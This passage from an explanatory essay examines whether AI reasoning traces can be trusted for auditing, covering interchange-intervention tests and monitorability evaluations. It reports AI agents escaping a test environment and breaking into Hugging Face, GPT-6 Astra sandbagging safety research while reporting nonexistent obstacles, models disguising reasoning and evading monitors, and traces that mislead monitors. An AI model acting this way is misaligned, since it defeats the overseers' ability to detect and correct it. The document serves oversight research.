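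### Several accounts of the same network

A hidden state usually carries many kinds of information, so swapping the whole vector may transfer more than the product. Swapping single neurons may transfer too little, because a quantity is often spread across many of them. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) rotates the hidden state into new coordinates, swaps some of them, and rotates it back. Learning the rotation from data makes the method more flexible but also easier to fit to a wrong hypothesis.

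In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) allowed any reversible transformation instead of just a rotation. They proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, some such transformation makes any given algorithm fit any network that solves the task.

They also tested this on language models with sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". With a flexible transformation, swaps produced the predicted name every time, even in models with random weights, which could not do the task. With rotations and similar linear maps, accuracy was nearly perfect only in the fully trained model. The flexible transformation was evidently performing some of the computation that the network was hypothesized to perform.

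Simple transformations do not guarantee a unique account either. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a tiny network to compute XOR, which is 1 when its two inputs differ and 0 when they match. They searched the network exhaustively and found 85 circuits (subsets of the network) that reproduced its behaviour perfectly, with an average of about 536 interpretations each. When they started from two candidate algorithms instead, they found that both fitted the network, with 159 ways of matching them to it with perfect interchange accuracy.

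The problem was worse in larger networks. As the hidden layers widened from two to five neurons, the median number of circuit interpretations grew from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number but still left more than one. All these networks were far smaller than a language model, and Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not carry over. But they argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at larger scale needs to show why.

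One reply is that an explanation doesn't have to be unique to be useful. Méloux and colleagues describe a debate on this point. Makelov and colleagues warned that a swap can activate a pathway the model does not normally use, and so give a false picture of its mechanism. Wu and colleagues answered, among other things, that the resulting explanation still lets researchers predict and control the model's behaviour.

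This reply is convincing if the aim is to control a model, but less convincing if an auditor wants to know how the model reached a particular answer. An experimenter could change 107 to 101 through a dormant pathway that had no part in producing the 107.

An auditor only needs to distinguish between accounts that differ on whether the written product determined the answer. One account might be that it did, and another that the model took the answer directly from the prompt. Accounts that differ only on how the model multiplies don't need to be separated. The experimenter should choose swaps for which the competing accounts predict different answers, and should decide in advance what kind of transformation is permitted.

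### New inputs and known cases

Testing on new inputs guards against a hypothesis that fits only the examples used to develop it. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that patching results apply only to the kinds of prompt tested. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, lists success on held-out examples as one sign of strong evidence for a circuit.

A stronger causal test would use inputs with different wording or larger numbers, because new inputs of the same kind are not always enough. Sutter and colleagues measured accuracy on held-out sentences, and their flexible transformations still succeeded on models with random weights. The experimenter should also repeat the whole procedure on a network with random weights, where it should fail.

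The test should also give the right result for networks whose mechanism is known. Geiger and colleagues' 2023 paper includes a network with hand-set weights that follows a chosen algorithm, and the computation in Belay's networks has to pass through z₂ and z₃. The test also needs negative cases, such as a network that writes the product but has no connection from the product to the answer. As with models trained to fail in a chosen way, success on these cases does not guarantee success on ordinary models, but failure would be a good reason to reject the test.

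### How much remains unexplained

Suppose 100 swaps produce the predicted answer 70 times, the original answer 20 times and some other answer 10 times. The interchange accuracy is 70%. When the original answer remains, the model may be computing the product another way. The other answers suggest that the swap damaged the model or that the hypothesis was wrong. A study should report these outcomes separately, along with the accuracy expected by chance, which is about 50% for two equally likely answers.

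Even a successful swap may explain only part of the effect. Let D be the model's score for 101 minus its score for 107. The experimenter can compare the swap with an ordinary run on 16 × 6 + 5, where the whole prompt favours 101:

share explained = (D after the swap − D in the base run) / (D in the ordinary run on 16 × 6 + 5 − D in the base run)

If D is −6 in the base run, 3 after the swap and 6 in the comparison run, the share is 9/12, or 75%. The model now answers 101, so counting only answers would miss the remaining 25%. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* scales its results in a similar way.

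No agreed threshold separates a good account from a bad one. An account that explains 95% of cases may adequately describe how a model usually does arithmetic, but the other 5% could include the cases in which the model followed a hidden hint.

### Whether the standard is too costly

The most obvious objection is that all this would be impractical for a long trace. A trace of 10,000 tokens in a model with 36 layers has 360,000 hidden states, and testing each one separately would take as many runs. Testing every pair would take about 65 billion. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues cite the computation required as a limit on how many prompts and models they could test. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) patches only every fifth layer and the second-to-last layer to save computation. It also leaves out prompts whose clean and corrupted versions have different numbers of tokens, because their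 positions do not line up. The arithmetic example has this problem in models that treat each digit as a token, since 102 has three digits and 96 has two.

A bigger difficulty is that many traces offer no exact prediction to test. If an experimenter changes a product in an arithmetic trace, they can calculate the new answer, but no formula gives the new decision when they change one consideration in a long assessment of a job applicant. Ding and colleagues used artificial arithmetic problems for this reason. For open-ended tasks, the experimenter may be able to predict only the direction of the change, such as a higher chance of rejection, and more kinds of damage could produce that change than could produce an exact predicted answer.

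The amount of computation is easier to reduce. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend testing large parts of the model first and then smaller ones, using fast approximations such as gradient estimates where necessary. The experimenter can then run the full test only on the few steps that matter. Most claims also need to meet only part of the standard.

| Claim | What the test needs | What it can leave out |
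|---|---|---|
| A hint influenced the answer | Repeated runs with and without the hint | Any test of hidden states |
| The answer depends on a written step | An edit with a predicted new answer, and a matched irrelevant edit | Finding the hidden state that holds the result |
| A hidden state carries the product | Swaps that distinguish rival hypotheses, matched controls and new inputs | Agreement with the written trace |
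| The answer came through the written product | Everything in the row above, plus separate changes to the text and the hidden state | A full account of how the model multiplied |
| Nothing important bypassed the trace | The whole standard, including joint swaps and a measure of what remains unexplained | Only routes too weak to change the answer |

Showing that no bypass exists is much harder than showing that one does. One well-controlled swap can reveal a bypass, but ruling out every bypass requires testing combinations of states that nobody has yet searched in a large model.

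## What an auditor can conclude from a trace

Nobody can yet show that a large model's trace includes all the important computation, but an auditor often has a narrower question, such as whether a coding agent cheated on a test. A trace can help answer that even if it leaves out much of the computation. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) therefore argue in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* that oversight needs monitorability rather than full faithfulness. Monitorability is how well an observer can predict specified properties of a model's behaviour from what they can see, in this case the trace.

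Guan and colleagues consider full faithfulness too strict a requirement for a safety measure, and hard or impossible to measure. They give the example of a model that does a long multiplication without writing down 2 × 2 = 4 because it has already learned that fact. The trace omits a step, so it is not fully faithful, but a monitor that has also learned the fact can follow it. In their account, monitoring fails either because the trace lacks the relevant information or because the monitor can't understand it.

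This is a sensible standard for deciding which runs to review, but it requires only a reliable association between the trace and the behaviour. The toy model that copies its answer from the prompt and writes the same bit in its trace is perfectly monitorable, even though its trace has no effect on its answer. An auditor can rely on such a trace while the association holds, but has less reason to expect it to hold for a new kind of prompt or after further training, because the answer does not depend on the trace.

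### How OpenAI measures monitorability

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) introduced 13 evaluations of three kinds. In each, researchers know something about the model's behaviour and check whether a monitor, usually another language model, can find it in the trace.

| Kind of test | What the researchers know | What the monitor looks for |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention | A change to the prompt, such as a hint, made an answer more common | Signs that the change influenced the answer |
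| Process | A correct solution must follow one of a few known paths | The steps the model took |
| Outcome-property | The output has a property they can check, such as cheating on a coding test | Signs of that property in the reasoning or actions |

The score, g-mean², is the true-positive rate multiplied by the true-negative rate. Suppose a model cheats in 100 runs and behaves honestly in another 100. If the monitor flags 80 of the cheating runs and 10 of the honest ones, the rates are 0.8 and 0.9, and the score is 0.72. A monitor that flags every run scores 1 × 0 = 0, and random flagging averages at most 0.25.

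Intervention tests need an adjustment because the model would sometimes have given the hinted answer without the hint. If a hint raises that answer's frequency from 20% to 80%, at least (80 − 20)/80, or 75%, of the hinted answers were due to the hint, but nobody can tell which ones. The monitor therefore gets full credit for true positives if it flags at least 75% of the hinted answers. This standard is too easy to meet when the effect is small. If the frequency rises from 40% to 42%, flagging 5% would be enough.

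OpenAI found that most frontier reasoning models were fairly monitorable. In almost every setting, monitors that read the trace did substantially better than monitors that saw only actions and outputs. Longer reasoning generally helped. However, monitorability was very low on Scruples, which tests whether monitors can detect reasoning about pleasing the user, so an average over the whole suite is a poor guide to any one kind of behaviour.

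A smaller model that reasons for longer can roughly match a larger model that reasons briefly, and be easier to monitor. OpenAI calls the extra computation this requires a "monitorability tax". The models compared spanned a hundredfold range of pretraining compute, but OpenAI trained each one only once, and the medium-sized model did not fit the trend.

Monitors also did better when researchers asked the model a follow-up question, such as whether it had used the hint, and showed the monitors the trace from its reply. Seeing only the follow-up answer helped less. An auditor can use this method after the model has given its original answer, but the new trace could be a rationalisation of that answer.

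### Filtering out chance effects

In April 2026 Guan and colleagues revised how the intervention tests select questions. They run the model on each question 30 times with the intervention and 30 times without it. Originally, they kept every question where the target behaviour was more common with the intervention. If an intervention has no effect, about half the questions can pass this filter by chance.

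Requiring a larger difference removes many of these, but it also favours questions where chance exaggerated the effect. Guan and colleagues now use 18 runs from each group to select questions and the other 12 to calculate the score. A question qualifies if the difference in the selection runs is more than 1.96 times its standard error, a measure of how much it would vary by chance.

For example, suppose the hinted answer appears in 4 of 18 runs without the hint. If it appears in 8 of 18 with the hint, the difference is 22 percentage points, which is below the threshold of about 30. If it appears in 12, the difference is 44 points and the question qualifies.

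The new method changed one finding, from a test of sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms. Guan and colleagues found that the model had largely stopped sandbagging late in a reinforcement learning run, so the monitor was searching for reasons behind errors made by chance. This had made monitorability seem to fall. Under the new rule, fewer than 10% of questions qualify from about step 600 onwards, and they no longer report a score for those steps.

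The stricter rule usually excludes a hint that shifts an answer by 10 percentage points. Macar and colleagues' experiments suggest that a hint can work through many small nudges that a reader would not notice. The evaluations therefore provide the least evidence about weak influences, which may be the hardest to see in a trace.

### Limits of the evaluations

Filtering also makes models hard to compare. A hint that sways one model may not affect another, so their scores can be based on different questions, and sometimes on very few. A difference in score might reflect the questions rather than the traces.

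Process tests depend on experts listing every valid solution. If a model finds a new one and describes it accurately, the test classifies its trace as uninformative. These tests also can't measure false alarms well, because a wrong answer doesn't show which approach the model tried.

The outcome-property tests include coding tasks that a model supposedly can't pass without cheating. Some limit the program to a fraction of a reference solution's length. But the reference may be wordy, and a model may meet the limit honestly with a terse program. If 10 of 50 solutions counted as cheating are honest, a perfect monitor would flag only the other 40, and its measured true-positive rate would be 0.8.

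The three kinds of test also support different conclusions. Intervention tests measure whether a model reveals what influenced it, and process tests measure whether it writes out its steps. Only outcome-property tests directly measure whether a monitor can catch misbehaviour, so they deserve more weight when that is the auditor's aim.

OpenAI acknowledges that its tests may be unrealistic and that models may recognise them. The Brazilian magazine Exame (2026) reports on a November study of six models. The models wrote that they might be under evaluation in 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one test, depending on the model, but in 4.6% to 23.5% of sampled episodes from real use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. If a model treats a task as a possible test, its trace may differ from the one it would write in real use.

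### Tasks that are too hard without a trace

Korbak and colleagues argue that long calculations have to pass through the text, so an auditor has more reason to rely on a trace when the model could not have done the task without one. If a model regularly succeeds with a trace and fails without one, it must be using the trace for something.

Success rates give a rough lower bound on how often a model needs a trace to answer correctly. On Liu and colleagues' three tasks, Qwen3-4B solved at most 18% of problems without a trace and at least 92.5% with one. At least about 80% of its correct answers therefore required a trace ((92.5 − 18)/92.5). The calculation doesn't show which answers these were or which sentences in the trace mattered.

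Evidence from larger models supports the same conclusion. Dhoot and Hao found little concealment when using a hint required a calculation. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it warned that the model was more likely than earlier ones to disguise its reasoning. But Astra could not yet do so consistently on more complicated problems, according to *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet* (Bensinger, 2026). OpenAI had also seen no evidence that Astra hid reasoning inside unrelated text, and suggested that the risk of evasion might be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

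The argument assumes that the researchers know what the model can do without a trace. A test that tells the model to answer immediately may underestimate this. In Brauer and colleagues' experiment, filler alone nearly doubled DeepSeek V3's score, so a test without filler would have made those problems look harder for the model than they were. A test would also underestimate a model that deliberately underperformed on it.

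An auditor should also ask whether the behaviour under investigation would itself require long reasoning. Repairing a large program may take thousands of tokens of reasoning, while deciding to write a lookup table for the visible tests may take almost none. A long trace is then good evidence that the model needed to write about the repair, but the decision to cheat may not appear in it.

A further assumption is that the model is not a looped transformer, which passes its hidden states through the same layers several times before it writes a token. Looping gives a model a way to carry a result from a late layer back to an early one without writing tokens. A 36-layer model that looped four times could perform 144 layers of computation in sequence without writing anything. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) cites a press report that GPT-6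 Astra is a looped transformer. If the report is correct, results from conventional models would underestimate what GPT-6 Astra can compute without writing tokens.

Even when all these assumptions hold, an auditor still has to test whether a particular step does what it appears to do.

### Why OpenAI expects monitoring to get harder

A judgement that a task is too hard without a trace applies to a particular model at a particular time. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (10 November 2026) studied how training and design affect two proxies for monitorability: how well a model performs without a trace, and controllability, which is how well it can change its trace on request.

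Performance without a trace improved with some architecture changes and with lower perplexity in the base model (the model before fine-tuning). Pretraining directly optimizes for lower perplexity, which means better prediction of text. draganover collects further evidence that lower perplexity and better performance without a trace go together, and urges all frontier developers to publish the relationship for their own models.

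Some of the loss may be offset if people give better models harder work. The trace's value to an auditor depends on the gap between the tasks a model does and the tasks it can do without writing out its reasoning. If both become harder at the same rate, the trace could remain necessary for the work as a whole, but simple decisions within that work would still become easier to make without writing anything down.

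The evidence on controllability changed quickly during 2026. In March, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* presented low controllability as reassuring, because a model that can't reshape its trace is less able to mislead a monitor. In one test, models had to answer a genetics question without using the word "chromosome" in the trace. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* gives success rates from 0.1% for DeepSeek R1 to 36.1% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with most models below 10%.

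Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports that by September the rate was 60.9% for GPT-6 Astra, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, and 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking. These figures are for traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens. Models control longer traces less well, so the figures are not directly comparable with some of the March figures, but the difference among the three models is large.

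The effect of reinforcement learning on controllability is less clear. The March study found that it cut controllability by more than a factor of ten, while the November study found that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can each increase it. The effect of reinforcement learning evidently depends on how developers train a model, so an auditor can't infer controllability just from knowing that a model had reinforcement learning.

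OpenAI calls both proxies imperfect, but concludes that together they indicate models will become harder to monitor through their traces as they become more intelligent. This is more pessimistic than its December 2025 study, which followed two large reinforcement learning runs and found no material loss of monitorability. The two conclusions are compatible, since the earlier study warned that larger runs might have a different effect.

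A model that can control its trace will not necessarily use that ability to deceive. Inc. Russia reports that, in some of the November tests, models with more control were no more successful against monitors. OpenAI's warnings about GPT-6 Astra also came largely from evaluations in which researchers had told it to evade monitoring. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the newsletter writer thezvi quotes OpenAI as saying that the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, was better at evading trace monitoring in some of these evaluations.

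The decline may be partly reversible. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra training stage that rewards traces for being informative about the model's own output. They tested it on three models whose earlier training had made their traces less monitorable, and monitorability improved in all three. The reward doesn't use a monitor, so this stage doesn't train the model to satisfy one.

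However, the reward is based on mutual information between the trace and the output, so a rationalisation that ends by stating the answer would also score well. Bakker and Anwar report that their training made the trace more relevant to the final answer, which is a better sign than consistency alone. This result and the training changes that Jia and colleagues tested suggest that the forecast describes what will happen if developers do not act to prevent it.

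### When the trace misleads the monitor

Showing a monitor the full trace as well as the actions can make it miss more violations. In a simulated security exercise by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), GPT-6.2 Astra checked records of GPT-6 Astra's behaviour for violations. Exame reports that GPT-6.2 Astra missed 19% of the violating records when it saw only the actions and 51% when it also saw the full trace.

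According to Exame, OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra doesn't give the number of records or explain why the monitor did worse. Chance is unlikely to explain a gap this large unless there were very few records. With 50 independent records in each condition, for example, the 95% confidence interval for the increase would be roughly 14 to 50 percentage points.

The g-mean² score depends on false alarms as well as misses. The true-positive rate fell from 0.81 to 0.49 with the trace, but false alarms may have fallen too. For the score to stay the same, the monitor would need to have wrongly flagged at least 40% of innocent records when it saw only the actions. That is possible, but a monitor that misses half of all violations would be a poor safeguard even with no false alarms.

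The monitor may have excused behavior it would otherwise have flagged because the trace contained plausible justifications for it. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue that something has gone wrong.

Misses may also have increased because the two models shared blind spots. AISI raised this risk because both came from the same family. OpenAI had temporarily asked AISI to use only OpenAI's models to process full traces, and AISI said the restriction made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare. A test with monitors from several developers could show whether the increase depends on this pairing.

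The result conflicts with OpenAI's finding that monitors generally do much better with traces, but it concerns one monitor, one monitored model and one simulation. It is best read as a reason to check whether the trace helps in each setting. As a simple precaution, an auditor can judge each record twice, first from the actions alone and then with the trace, and investigate any record that looks suspicious either time. Because the trace can then add a reason for concern but can't remove one, this would miss no more violations than the first judgement alone, though it would raise more false alarms.

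### Internal states and readable traces

These problems strengthen the case for putting more effort into studying hidden states directly. A model will never write down everything it computes, because each token requires a large computation inside the network. Readable traces are also a by-product of a method for improving performance, so developers may abandon them if another method works better. Relying on models to be bad at misleading monitors is risky too, because their other abilities are improving so fast. On this view, researchers should also prepare for a time when traces are no longer useful.

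Korbak and colleagues agree that trace monitoring is imperfect and fragile, but they still recommend investing in it alongside other safety methods, and they ask frontier developers to consider how their decisions will affect it. Traces are available now, and an auditor can read one without first knowing which variable to look for among the millions of numbers in a model's computation.

Hidden states contain more of the computation than the text does, so internal methods are the better long-term way to address influences that never reach the text. But they can't yet replace traces, because hidden states are hard to interpret. Probes have limits, and Belay searched a small trained network for an intermediate value without finding it.

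For current models, the two approaches mostly complement each other. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) treats monitoring of reasoning and actions as one of several layers of protection, along with measures such as isolating models from the internet. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes a system in which probes first look for patterns in a model's internal activity. Other models then examine its reasoning and tool use, and investigative agents can review the full transcript.

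OpenAI replayed an incident from July 2026 through this system. OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In the replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the escape and more than 30 hours before the break-in. But OpenAI already knew what had happened before the test, and the result doesn't show how much the traces contributed. A later incident is stronger evidence because the system flagged it during training. A model had reached the live internet, and the alert came within 15 minutes.

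The approaches conflict when a new design improves performance by moving reasoning out of the text. Researchers who expect to read hidden states soon may accept such a design. But researchers can establish little from hidden states today, so there is a good case for keeping traces readable and accepting the monitorability tax where mistakes would be serious.

### Matching claims to evidence

The evidence an auditor needs depends on the claim. Starting an investigation requires little evidence, because the auditor can correct a false alarm later. A suspicious trace is enough, even if the model never acted on what it wrote. A suspicious action still deserves attention when the trace looks innocent.

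An auditor needs experiments to support a claim about causes. To establish that a stated reason produced the answer, the auditor has to show both that the reason influenced the text and that the model then used the text to reach it.

The claim that nothing besides the reasoning in the trace affected the model's behaviour is the hardest to support. When GPT-6 Astra worked on safety research, OpenAI researchers noticed it abandoning working solutions and reporting obstacles that didn't exist. According to OpenAI's report, quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, the trace in most of those sessions contained no obvious decision to underperform, and the monitors did not flag the behaviour as misalignment.

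The researchers then gave Astra matched coding tasks, described as either safety research or capabilities work. Astra completed about 10% of the items on a hidden marking scheme when the tasks were described as safety research, and about 16% when they were described as capabilities work. The comparison revealed an effect of the description that reading individual traces had mostly missed. It did not establish a motive, and an OpenAI researcher said there was no evidence that the underperformance was strategic. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that the absence of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings.

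| Claim | Evidence that supports it | Evidence that is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| "This deserves investigation" | A suspicious statement in the trace, a suspicious action, or a conflict between the two | None of these is needed together with another, but an innocent-looking trace does not cancel a suspicious action |
| "The answer depended on this text" | Repeated runs in which an edit produces a predicted new answer and a matched irrelevant edit does not | A sensible step, a high gradient share, or a task that is too hard without any trace |
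| "This stated reason produced the answer" | Changes to the reason that alter the trace and the answer as predicted, plus separate changes to the text and hidden states that show which route the model used | The model giving the reason in its trace or repeating it when asked |
| "No other factor mattered" | No available test establishes this for a large model; comparisons across many runs can rule out large effects of the particular factors tested | A trace that mentions no other factor, a high monitorability score, or a probe that finds nothing |
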